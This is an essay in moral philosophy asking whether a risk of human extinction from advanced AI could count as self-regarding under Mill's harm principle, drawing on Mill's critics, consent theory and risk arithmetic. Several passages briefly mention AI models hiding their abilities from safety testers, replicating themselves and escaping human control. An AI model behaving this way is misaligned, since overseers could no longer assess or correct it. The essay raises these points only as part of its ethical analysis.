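# Is the risk of human extinction a self-regarding risk?

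## What Mill meant by self-regarding conduct

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed the harm principle, under which society may use compulsion of any kind against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Conduct is self-regarding if this principle protects it from compulsion, though others may still advise, argue and disapprove. The usual examples are religious worship, diet, drinking at home and dangerous sports.

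Liberal societies mostly let people gamble with their own lives. Extinction risk, the probability that an act or policy leads to the death of all human beings, does not seem to be self-regarding in this way. But some acts that carry it, above all building very powerful AI systems, could also bring large benefits to the people they endanger. Someone who wants those benefits and accepts the danger may think of it as a patient thinks of risky surgery, as a risk to their own life that they are entitled to take. Whether that view could ever be correct about a risk that everyone shares depends on what conduct Mill counted as self-regarding, and on what conditions.

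### The harm principle

Mill states the principle in Chapter I of the essay, where he writes of the person society wants to restrain: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Paternalism is interfering with people against their will for their own good, and the principle rules it out for adults of ordinary understanding. Mill excluded children and what he called backward states of society from the rule. Few readers now accept the second exclusion, and it would make no sense for a danger facing all peoples at once.

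Mill used "compulsion" broadly enough to include a campaign of ostracism, which needs the same justification as a fine, because he feared the pressure of public opinion at least as much as the law. Persuasion needs no such justification, so people may reason with a reckless neighbour, plead with him and tell him he is a fool. In chapter IV, Mill regretted that good manners stopped them from doing this more often.

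Mill held that society has jurisdiction over conduct that harms others, or may harm them, but must still ask whether interfering would do more good than harm. In chapter V of *On Liberty*, he gives the example of a candidate who wins a competitive examination. The losers suffer a real loss because of the winner, but society does well to leave the winner alone because people in general gain from open competition. To judge whether to interfere, Mill looked to utility, which he took to be the final standard in ethics, and he said he would not argue from abstract right.

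### Four passages that draw the line

Mill defined the protected region of conduct a few paragraphs after he stated the principle. It includes conduct that affects only the person who engages in it, and conduct that affects other people "only with their free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation".

An act that might kill everyone does not affect only the person who does it, so it could be self-regarding only if the others affected gave what Mill called their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". "Free" and "voluntary" exclude agreement given under threat. "Undeceived" excludes agreement to something other than what will actually happen. "Participation" suggests that Mill was thinking of people who join in, and a person who merely fails to object has not obviously joined in. In chapter IV Mill put the boundary slightly differently, protecting conduct that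 "needs not affect them unless they like". A private gambling club fits that description because, although its members may ruin one another, they chose to take part and can stop going.

Self-regarding conduct is conduct that directly affects only the person who engages in it, or affects others only with their free and informed consent. Later commentators supplied the label "other-regarding" for conduct that directly affects other people who have not consented.

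By conduct that affects only himself, Mill meant conduct that does so "directly, and in the first instance", because whatever affects a man may affect others through him. In Chapter IV, he granted that a man who drinks himself into illness grieves his family, becomes less useful to everybody and sets a poor example, but he still held that the man should be free to drink. If the drinker breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody, for instance by failing to pay his creditors or feed his children, he is answerable for the debt or the neglect, not for the drinking. Similarly, a policeman deserves punishment for being drunk on duty but not for getting drunk at home.

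The effects that Mill set aside are those that reach other people through damage to the agent, such as a widow's grief or an employer's loss of a worker. In an extinction, the other deaths do not result from the agent's death, and they would happen even if the agent alone survived. A dangerous project therefore does not fall under Mill's qualification merely because the path from a laboratory's decision to a worldwide catastrophe would be long and roundabout. Mill also allowed interference with earlier links in a causal chain, not only the last. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to the scholar Mark Tunick, collects several examples. Mill would allow the punishment of someone who instigates a killing, if the act follows and a probable connection exists. In a letter of 1868 he called for greater efforts against receivers of stolen goods, although other people do the stealing.

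Mill also wrote in chapter IV that a case belongs to morality or law, rather than liberty, wherever there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. A society therefore need not wait for the injury before it acts. The principle could be useful against extinction only if applied beforehand, because nobody would be left afterwards to hold the guilty to account.

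Mill gave no threshold or test for a "definite" risk. The surrounding text favours the reading that a risk is definite when it falls on particular people or breaks a particular duty, rather than when its probability is large or well measured. Just before using the word, Mill gives the example of a policeman drunk on duty, whose lapse would hurt nobody on most evenings. Just after, he contrasts definite risk with "contingent" or "constructive" injury, which comes from conduct that violates no specific duty and causes no perceptible hurt to any assignable individual except the agent. An extinction risk falls on every person now alive, and each of them is assignable. People who think the probability of a given catastrophe is close to zero can still deny that there is any real risk, but that dispute has to be settled by evidence.

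In chapter V of *On Liberty*, Mill accepted that governments may act to prevent crimes and accidents, but he warned that this power is far easier to abuse than the power to punish, because one can present almost any freedom as helping some wrongdoer. The power to prevent catastrophes is open to the same abuse, since an inventive official could link much harmless research to a risk of extinction. For poisons, Mill favoured the least restrictive measure that would be effective. He would have required sellers to label the bottle and record the buyer's name and purpose, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale.

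Chapter V also contains the passage most useful to a defender of collective risk-taking. Mill writes that an individual's liberty in his own affairs implies a "corresponding liberty in any number of individuals" to regulate by mutual agreement what concerns them jointly and concerns nobody else. *On Liberty* sets no limit on the number, so twenty people may agree to explore a flooded cave just as two may. If everyone alive agreed to a risk, nobody would be left outside the agreement to object. Read literally, the passage might then make even a risk to the whole species their own affair.

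Mill saw no difficulty with mutual agreement so long as all the persons concerned go on willing the same thing. If some changed their minds, he held that they should generally keep their engagements, except for promises that violate the rights of third parties and contracts of slavery. He did not mention majorities in this passage, but in chapter I he wrote that what people call self-government is in practice the government "of each by all the rest". A group that outvotes its dissenters has not reached a mutual agreement with them.

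### Stephen's objection and two repairs

Many readers of Mill have doubted that any acts belong in the protected class of self-regarding conduct. Nobody lives in isolation, they object, so nearly everything a person does affects someone else. Mill stated this objection himself in chapter IV, and James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, pressed it hardest among his contemporaries in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Stephen thought that dividing acts into those that regard oneself and those that regard others was as silly as dividing them into those that happen in time and those that happen in space, since every act happens in both. In his second edition of 1874, he called the attempt "altogether fallacious and unfounded" (quoted in Saunders, *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, 2016).

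According to *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, the foreword to a 1993 edition of his book, Stephen ranked privacy among the most important liberties and thought that law was too clumsy a tool for family life. But he rejected any simple principle that would settle cases in advance. He wanted people to ask in each case what good compulsion would do and what harm.

If Stephen was right, a risk to everyone's life is certainly not self-regarding, but neither is drinking a second glass of wine, so the classification no longer distinguishes between them. This is most serious for those who want a protected class of conduct to exist, including anyone who hopes to show that a shared gamble belongs in it. It therefore matters whether the class can be saved, and by what test.

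In a 1960 paper, *A Re-Reading of Mill on Liberty*, J. C. Rees noted that Mill, in some crucial statements of his liberty principle, wrote of conduct that affects the *interests* of others. Rees argued that this is a narrower idea than conduct that affects others. An unusually sensitive person may suffer at the sight of a neighbour's clothes without having any interest at stake. Interests depend on standards of what matters and of what people may legitimately expect from each other. On this reading, a self-regarding act may affect any number of people, provided it does not affect their interests.

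The philosopher C. L. Ten thought that Rees had refuted the older view, on which self-regarding acts have no unwelcome effects on others, but he rejected Rees's replacement. Ten's chapter, from his book *Mill on Liberty* (1980), is available on The Victorian Web as *The Traditional Interpretation*. Rees made interests depend on social recognition. Ten objected that prevailing opinion would then decide how far a person's liberty extends, when Mill wanted to limit the power of that opinion. Ted Honderich tried to fix this by counting only the interests that people ought to have according to the principle of utility. Ten replied that the liberty principle would then add nothing to the principle of utility, which one might as well apply directly. He also found that Mill used "interests", "affects" and "concerns" interchangeably. He suggested instead discounting the effects that people suffer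 only because they dislike what someone does or think it immoral.

These disputes concern offence and disgust, as in Mill's example of a Muslim majority that wants to forbid pork, and they don't bear on extinction. Staying alive is an interest by any standard a society is likely to recognise, and objecting to a risk of being killed is not a matter of taste. A risk to everyone's life is therefore not self-regarding on either Rees's reading or Ten's.

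Ben Saunders thought that self-regarding acts can be distinguished from others well enough, but that commentators are wrong to use this distinction to settle where Mill would allow interference. Mill protected some conduct that plainly affects other people, because they had consented to it. He also allowed some interference with people who endangered only themselves. In Chapter V of *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. A bystander may seize him and turn him back, since he does not wish to fall into the river. Once he knows that the bridge is dangerous, he may cross if he likes, so long as the harm is not certain.

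Consent explains both exceptions. The man at the bridge has not consented to a danger he knows nothing about. Saunders therefore rewrote the principle to permit interfering with someone's liberty only to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it. He added that a harm someone consents to is still a harm. A person who agrees to a risk and then dies has lost as much as anyone else, but nobody has wronged them.

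This reading of Mill is open to doubt. Mill's opening statement refers to harm *to others*, which Saunders had to treat as deliberate overstatement. His evidence is a remark in another of Mill's essays about writers who aim at too much in order to achieve enough, and he granted that it is not conclusive. The doubt has little practical effect for extinction risk, because Mill's own definition also protects consensual harm. The two versions differ over people who unknowingly endanger only themselves. An act that endangers consenting partners is equally free from interference either way, but Saunders would not call it self-regarding, whereas the definition given earlier does.

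Under this test, much depends on the quality of the consent. Saunders suggested that people may accept weak evidence of consent when the possible harm is slight, but should require stronger evidence as the danger grows. By that rule, an extinction risk would require the strongest evidence.

### A dangerous climb

Suppose a woman sets out alone on a difficult rock face. She is an experienced adult, she knows that the route has killed people, and nobody is below her. By Mill's definition the climb is self-regarding, because her parents' fear and her friends' possible grief would come through what happens to her. If she has small children who depend on her, others may hold her to her duty to support them, but their complaint would be about the children's support, not the climb itself. Rees would reach the same result on the ground that her parents' anxiety, however painful, does not injure their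 interests, while her children do have an interest in being supported. For Saunders, the only person in danger is the climber, and she consents. If she did not know that frost had loosened the upper section, all three would let a passer-by hold her back long enough to tell her, though only Saunders has a principle that covers this without a special exception. Stephen might also leave her alone, but his reason would be that a ban on climbing would do more harm than it prevented.

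Now suppose she ropes herself to a partner. If she falls, she may pull him off the face, which would endanger him even if she survived. He knows the route as well as she does and wants to climb it, so Mill's consent clause keeps the climb in the protected class, and so does Saunders's test. Rees's test, which looks only at interests, would exclude the climb because the partner's life is an interest of his whether or not he agreed to risk it. To keep the climb in the class, a follower of Rees has to bring back the consent clause as a separate rule.

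The partner's agreement protects the climb from interference only while it is genuine. If she falsely told him that the route was easy, he has not consented to the climb they are making, and his friends may stop it for his sake. If he loses his nerve halfway up and asks to go down, he no longer wants what they both agreed to, so their case is no longer simple, and the rope makes it hard for either of them to leave.

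There may also be walkers on the path below. The climbers are likely to dislodge stones, and the walkers have not agreed to the risk. Under Mill's definition, and on Rees's and Saunders's readings, the danger to the walkers gives society a reason to intervene, which the two climbers cannot remove by agreeing between themselves. At first sight, an act that risks human extinction resembles this climb, with all of humanity as the walkers.

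### What turns on the classification

If an extinction risk were self-regarding, anyone who wanted to stop it would need a paternalistic justification. They would have to claim the right to protect competent people from a choice that was theirs to make, and Mill denied that anybody has this right. They could argue, publish warnings, and hold people back long enough to inform them, as in Mill's example of the unsafe bridge. Beyond that, they would have to let people take the risk.

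If the risk is other-regarding, the harm principle permits interference, and nobody needs to show that the risk-takers are misjudging their own good. The argument is then about ordinary policy questions: how large the danger is, what benefits a prohibition would sacrifice, and whether something milder would work. An opponent of restriction can still win that argument, but he cannot end it by saying that the risk is his own affair.

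Mill's principle may also permit interference with people who did not create the danger. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes a long dispute between scholars who think Mill allowed interference only with conduct that causes harm and others who think he allowed it wherever it would prevent harm. The second group can point to his view that society may compel a witness to testify or a bystander to save a life. On their reading, a government could place duties on people who did not contribute to an extinction risk if those duties would reduce it, while on the narrower reading it could restrain only the people who contribute to the risk.

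Another uncertainty is whom a society may protect. Saunders (2022), in *Harm to What Others?*, finds that Mill wavered between two positions. Sometimes he treated interference as self-defence, which would let a society protect only its own members. Elsewhere he supported humanitarian intervention abroad and laws against cruelty to animals, which protect outsiders. For most risks one would have to choose between these positions, but an extinction risk threatens the members of every society, so each society has grounds to act even if it may protect only its own members.

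Whoever has to judge a particular case needs answers to these questions, and the order matters, because a clear answer to an early one may make some of the later ones unnecessary:

1. When one person accepts the risk, does everybody else's risk stay as it was?
2. If it does not, has everyone affected consented?
3. If some have not, can the consent of the others count as theirs?
4. Can humanity consent as a single body, whatever its members say one by one?
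5. If there is no consent, can a better life expectancy for each person take its place?
6. What would change if every living person really did agree?
7. Would it be paternalistic to stop the risk even so?

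## First test: does accepting the risk leave other people's risk unchanged?

A solo climber can decide how much danger to face, by picking an easier route or staying at home, without changing the risk to people in the next valley. Much the same is true of a smoker who goes outside to smoke and a patient who volunteers for experimental surgery. If the operation kills 1% of patients, only those who have it run that risk, so two patients who disagree about the operation can both have what they want.

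An extinction risk is indivisible, meaning that everyone faces it and nobody can take it or decline it alone. If an AI project has a 1% chance of killing everybody, its supporters and opponents all face that 1%. Exposure may vary a little with age, since a catastrophe thirty years away threatens a child more than a ninety-year-old, but neither can lower the risk by refusing it.

Being able to decline a risk on one's own is different from taking it voluntarily. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) had 75 Americans rate thirty activities and technologies on a scale from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Mountain climbing scored 1.61 and smoking 1.66, but surgery scored 3.99, close to electric power at 4.24, probably because illness leaves patients little choice. Even so, only the patient bears the risk of an operation. The first test concerns only the effect on other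 people, so heavy pressure to take a divisible risk, or eagerness to take an indivisible one, doesn't change the result.

### The arithmetic of a shared risk

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that a project has a 1% chance of killing all of them. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die. That is 0.01 for a single supporter of the project and about 80 million for everyone else combined, so the supporter bears one part in 8 billion of the expected harm. These figures average a 99% chance that nobody dies with a 1% chance that everybody does.

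If all 8 billion people had the experimental operation, the expected number of deaths would also be 80 million, so that number doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose half of humanity wants the gamble and half does not. With the operation, 4 billion people take a 1% risk, and all 40 million expected deaths are among people who chose it. If the project goes ahead, the expected number of deaths is still 80 million, half of them among people who said no.

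The supporter may object that indivisibility harms him too, because if the opponents prevail he loses the benefits he was willing to gamble for. That loss is real, but stopping him from endangering others does not by itself endanger him. The comparison is harder if the project would also prevent deaths, for instance by curing diseases or making war less likely. The project should then be judged by the difference between everyone's prospects with it and without it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a large enough gain in life expectancy could outweigh the danger. But the project would still change the prospects of all 8 billion people, so it fails the first test even if it improves them.

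### Accepting, voting, paying and creating

Someone who says "I accept the risk" may only be describing an attitude, or may be about to act. Accepting a risk means being willing to bear it, whether or not one can bring it about. A person imposes a risk on others only by acting in a way that raises their risk without their consent, and acts differ enormously in how much they change the probability. The figures below are for a project with a 1% risk of extinction.

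| What a person does | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|
| Is willing to bear the risk | 0 |
| Pays 1,000 dollars towards a project that costs 100 billion | 0.8, if every dollar adds equally to the risk |
| Votes yes, among 6 billion voters | From almost none to about 800, depending on how close the vote is likely to be |
| Launches the project | About 80 million |

Being willing to accept a risk does not change anyone's risk. A woman who would gladly risk human extinction for a cure for ageing, but does not act on that willingness, has harmed nobody, and under the harm principle nobody may compel her to feel otherwise. Mill would also let her argue publicly for taking the risk, as long as she did not instigate a harmful act. But her willingness to accept the risk for herself does not show that she may create it for other people.

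The effect of a payment is harder to assess. The figure of 0.8 assumes that the risk grows in proportion to the money, but projects rarely work that way. The payment changes nothing if another investor would have supplied the same 1,000 dollars, but it might account for the entire risk if the project would otherwise have failed. Buying a subscription to an AI system is a payment of this sort, and most subscribers cannot tell which case they are in.

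Voting allows a more exact calculation. Suppose 6 billion people vote in a world referendum on whether the project should go ahead. One more yes vote changes the result only if the others split evenly. If each voter is as likely to vote yes as no, independently of the rest, the chance of an exact tie among *N* voters is about √(2/(π*N*)). For 6 billion voters, this is about 1 in 100,000. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives the same relationship, known as the Penrose square root law, under which a voter's power is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. The yes vote therefore adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a 1% risk, or 1 chance in 10 million that 8 billion people die, which amounts to 800 expected deaths.

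The result depends heavily on the even split. If each voter has a 50.001% chance of voting yes, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 320,000 and the expected deaths to about 250. At 50.01%, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10<sup>57</sup>, and the vote makes no practical difference. People have argued about such calculations for ordinary elections too. According to *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), a post on a libertarian philosophy blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman called a figure of 10<sup>−2,650</sup> for the chance that one vote is decisive "innumerate" and said that any model that gives such numbers is bad.

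Gelman had a point, because nobody knows voters' intentions to three decimal places, and it is more realistic to treat the split as uncertain. Suppose the yes share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. That range covers 600 million possible totals, only one of which is a tie, so the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 600 million and a yes vote adds about 0.13 expected deaths. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a more general result proved by the philosopher Toby Ord. He assumed only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak, and showed that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters.

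If one vote had a 1 in 6 billion chance of deciding the referendum, a yes vote would cause about 0.013 expected deaths. This is close to the 0.01 that the voter personally faces from the project. The figures are similar because a larger electorate puts more people in danger but makes each vote less likely to be decisive, and these effects roughly cancel. On Ord's estimate, a yes vote does about as much expected harm as exposing one stranger to a 1% risk of death.

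Evidence from real elections favours these lower figures. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used polls from the week before the 2008 American presidential election to estimate that an average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. In the four states where a vote was most likely to matter, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. If the roughly 130 million voters had each tossed a coin in a single national ballot, the chance would have been about 1 in 14,000. The figure of 800 deaths therefore applies to a vote in an extraordinarily close referendum, and the effect of a typical vote would be thousands of times smaller.

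A vote that changes other people's risk only slightly still changes it. Mill himself, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), described an elector's vote as power over others. The calculation for one voter also doesn't show what the voters do together. If 4 billion vote yes and 2 billion vote no, the result would have been the same without any single yes voter. But the 4 billion together have still imposed the risk on the 2 billion, and their wide margin does not relieve them of responsibility.

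A developer's decision settles whether a model is launched, so there is no need to discount its effect for the chance that the decision makes no difference. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) compared OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then about to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver at a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver could save five minutes by jumping the gap, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thought the developer had the stronger duty to hold back, partly because many more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

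A developer might answer that a rival would launch a similar system anyway. If so, the launch adds less risk than it seems to. But the developer would need evidence about what the rival will do, and the rival may be using the same excuse. If each company would stop provided the other did, neither can say the danger was coming anyway.

### The Trinity test

A few people have made a decision of this kind before. During the Second World War, physicists in the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* includes a recollection by the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Calculations reassured the physicists that a bomb could not get hot enough,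 and in July 1945 they exploded the first one in the Trinity test in New Mexico.

Emil Konopinski and two colleagues set out the calculations in a 1946 report. They concluded that heated air would always lose energy to radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, so a self-sustaining chain of reactions was unlikely. Häggström pointed to the report's last sentence, which describes further work as "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. He wrote as if the report came before the test, but it came a year after. By then several nuclear explosions had left the atmosphere intact, and the remaining doubt concerned much larger bombs. But his main point still holds, because the people in charge in 1945 had no better experimental evidence than Konopinski and his colleagues had in 1946.

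Before the Trinity test in 1945, the evidence left a small doubt about whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and cause human extinction. Scientists now know that it could not have, but anyone applying the harm principle before an act has to use the evidence available at the time. The physicists were presumably willing to face the danger. The test also exposed more than 2 billion other people to it, who had never heard of the project because it was secret. The prospect of ending the war might have justified the test, but it would not have made the risk self-regarding.

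Häggström saw a parallel in the technical report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research, but still released the model.

### The Faust parameter and repeated releases

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Existential catastrophe usually includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so his limit for extinction alone could be no higher.

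Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% measures his willingness to accept risk, but some readers took it for an estimate of how dangerous AI was. He corrected them about two weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* Someone could have a Faust parameter of 2%, believe the danger to be 30%, and want the whole enterprise stopped. Aaronson also happened to put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%, and the chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity at least as high. Both 2% figures date from 2023. His later post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He wrote there that because he had seen less far ahead than they had, the least he could do was update.

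Aaronson raised nobody's risk by publishing his Faust parameter. He was working at OpenAI that year, but on ways to make its products safer, such as watermarks that would identify text written by AI. A developer who treated the number as permission to go ahead would raise other people's risk. Suppose a project carries a 1% risk. That is within Aaronson's limit, but a neighbour of his might accept no more than one in a million. Each could keep to his own limit when deciding about surgery, but the project exposes them both to the same risk. The neighbour then faces a risk 10,000 times larger than he would accept, and no single level of risk would suit them both.

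Häggström, who applied the term to AI development generally, warned about using the parameter to judge a single release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7 too, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance of extinction after *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At 2% each, the total risk is 18% after ten releases, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. For the total risk from 35 releases to stay within 2%, each could carry no more than about 0.06%.

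The independence assumption may overstate the total risk. The danger might depend mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether a certain method of controlling AI systems works. Each safe release would then be some evidence that it does, and the total risk would grow more slowly. If the first release settled the question for all the rest, the total would stay at 2%. But each generation of systems is more capable than the last, and a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one, so past releases are poor evidence about the next. Either way, a limit on the risk from the whole course of AI development cannot also be the limit for each step. The same applies across companies, because humanity's risk does not stay at 2% when ten developers each allow themselves 2%.

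### Everyday acts and the need for a threshold

A defender of AI development can reply that everyday acts also carry some minute chance of global catastrophe. Häggström raised this point himself. In Sarajevo in 1914, a wrong turn and a chance meeting helped to start the First World War, and he supposed that whenever he crosses a street, the chance of setting off a comparable chain of events is greater than 10<sup>−30</sup>. If any chance of harming everyone made an act other-regarding, crossing a street would be other-regarding, and Stephen would have been right that the distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding acts is useless.

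A pedestrian has no reason to think that crossing the street makes a catastrophe more likely rather than less likely. Similarly, a driver's wrong turn might start a war or prevent one. As far as anyone can tell, these remote possibilities cancel out, so such acts leave other people's risk unchanged. The developer of a new system is in a different position if there is a known way the system could cause a catastrophe, such as by escaping human control, and no equally plausible way that withholding it could cause one.

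The remaining difference is size. With 8 billion people alive, a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> amounts to less than a billionth of a billionth of an expected death. A risk of one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström thought was a great many for a single product. But he would not treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss can lead to absurd conclusions, as critics of Pascal's Wager have long complained. He did not think decision theorists had solved this problem. He said only that his own limit was far above 10<sup>−30</sup> and far below the current risk, which he put at more than 10%, and that developers should have to show beforehand that the risk is small.

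One way to set a threshold is to look at the risks that societies already let people impose on strangers without their consent. Suppose, for illustration, that a car journey has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing somebody outside the car, and that the law rightly allows it. In a world of 8 billion people, an extinction risk of about 1 in 80 million billion would carry the same number of expected deaths. A 1% risk is 800 trillion times larger. Even a standard that allowed one expected death per act would limit the extinction risk to 1 in 8 billion. No standard that resembles the rules for ordinary dangers would allow a risk of 1%, or even of one in a million.

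Nobody can measure a probability as small as 1 in 80 million billion for a new technology. In practice, therefore, the threshold would exempt acts for which nobody can describe a plausible route to catastrophe, and would require a justification for the rest. A project above the threshold might still be worth allowing on balance, just as society lets people drive because driving is useful.

All these figures count only people now alive. Häggström noted that if we also count potential future people, using Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>, the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk rises from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, which include people living in other galaxies, even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> could mean an expected loss of trillions of lives, and it would be hard to justify crossing the street. Häggström has come to regard such arguments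 as an impractical detour. They are unnecessary for the first test, because the risk to people already alive is enough to make it other-regarding.

### Starr's comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much less risk people tolerate when they have not chosen it. He estimated the benefits and death rates of several activities and plotted the voluntary and involuntary ones separately. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his finding that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Many people have since repeated the number, often without Starr's qualifications.

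Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found little support for his conclusion. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had assigned it no benefit. When they fitted new curves without that point, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so the ratio between them was not constant. They judged any numerical relationship speculative. Starr had also counted motor vehicles and commercial aviation as involuntary, but Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated both nearer the voluntary end of the scale, at 3.04 and 2.88.

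Psychologists who questioned people directly found that voluntariness only partly explained people's acceptance of risk. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that acceptance also seemed to depend on how familiar and controllable a risk is, how well people understand it, how fairly it is distributed, and whether it could kill many people at once. These characteristics tend to occur together. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, people rated most of the activities they considered involuntary as hard to control. They rated nuclear power as highly involuntary and hard to control, and its potential for catastrophe as among the highest of the thirty activities.

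Even a reliable ratio would be a poor guide to extinction, because it concerns the risk to each person, not how many people share it. If a voluntary risk of 1% were acceptable, Starr's ratio would allow an involuntary risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 80,000 expected deaths across all of humanity. Slovic and colleagues explain that his method also assumed society had reached a nearly ideal balance of risks and benefits by trial and error. People could make cars safer by learning from crashes, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

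## Second test: has everyone affected consented?

Two climbers on one rope endanger each other, so their climb fails the first test, but Mill would let them climb because both agreed to it. An extinction risk also fails the first test, since nobody can take it or decline it alone. It could still be self-regarding if all 8 billion people who face it had given the "free, voluntary, and undeceived" consent that Mill required.

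### What valid consent requires

Mill's three adjectives cover most of what later writers have required of consent. According to the philosophy paper *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person can give valid consent only if she is capable of making the decision, agrees voluntarily and understands what she is authorising. Meg Leta Jones, a professor of communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University, told the magazine Dazed that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable". She thought technology companies' requests for consent usually fail to meet at least a couple of these conditions.

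The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes medicine's consent requirement as a veto that a single non-expert, the patient or research participant, holds over some interventions. That person can use the veto without persuading anyone or winning a vote.

Informed consent is already hard to obtain for AI. A surgeon can tell a patient that 1% of people die during an operation, because many people have had it. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI, and estimates of the risk differ widely. Aaronson's estimate in 2023 was around 2%. In the same year Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10% to 25%, according to Häggström.

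Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström argued that these tests cannot establish that a model is safe. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter in use, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them. If he is right, even a developer who wanted to inform the public would not know what number to give for the risk.

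The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong ran into the same difficulty with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Wong doubted that anyone could overcome people's ignorance about a technology when scientists were deeply uncertain about it themselves. Ignorance does not always rule out informed consent, however. The first patients to have a new operation can consent without knowing its death rate if the surgeon admits that nobody knows it. People could also consent to an AI risk if they learned how far the experts disagree and what the developer intends to build. But a developer often cannot predict what a finished system will be able to do, and consent to one system does not cover its successors.

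Consent can be free even when the alternatives are bad. A patient who will die without an operation has little choice, but her agreement counts, partly because the surgeon did not cause her disease. Consent is more doubtful when the people asking for it also create the pressure to give it. President Trump has opposed slowing down AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). An American who accepts the risk for that reason might refuse it if neither country were racing, and a Chinese citizen might accept it for fear of an American advantage. Each country's developers would then have their own citizens' permission, although none of those citizens wanted the race.

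A person must also be able to refuse. Wong asked how people could voluntarily consent to something they can't opt out of, such as spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, which would affect people all over the world. Refusing to accept an extinction risk protects a person only if the refusal stops the project for everybody. People may also miss the chance to withdraw consent later. A patient can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but people may not recognise their last chance to shut down a dangerous AI system.

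We can imagine a world without these obstacles, where scientists understand the danger well, governments have ended the race, and every adult can say no. Even there, everybody would have to be competent to consent and would have to actually do so.

### Children and the arithmetic of unanimity

About a quarter of humanity, some 2 billion people, is under 15, by United Nations estimates. Mill excluded children from the liberty he claimed for adults, so a ten-year-old's consent would not count, and a baby cannot consent at all. But extinction would harm children as much as anyone, so not everyone affected can give valid consent. A minimum age of 18 would exclude several hundred million more people, and some adults, such as those with severe dementia, cannot consent either.

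Mill's definition requires the consent of the people affected, so parents' consent on their children's behalf, as for an operation, does not meet it. Waiting until today's children are old enough to answer for themselves would not help, because other children would have been born by then.

Suppose we leave the children out and ask only the other 6 billion people. Suppose also that each of them has a 99.9999% chance of accepting the risk, which is far more agreement than any controversial proposal receives. The expected number of refusals is 6 billion × 0.000001, or 6,000. If people answer independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 6 billion times, which is about 1 in 10<sup>2606</sup>. The same willingness gives very different results in smaller groups:

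| Group | Expected refusals | Chance that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 climbers | 0.000002 | 99.9998% |
| 20 cave explorers | 0.00002 | 99.998% |
| A town of 100,000 | 0.1 | About 90% |
| A city of 10 million | 10 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 6 billion people | 6,000 | About 1 in 10<sup>2606</sup> |

For an even chance that all 6 billion people would consent, each person's chance of refusing would have to be about 1 in 9 billion. People do not answer independently, since they persuade one another and follow the same leaders. This could make unanimity much more likely than in the table. But the expected number of refusals depends only on the average willingness, so it would still be 6,000.

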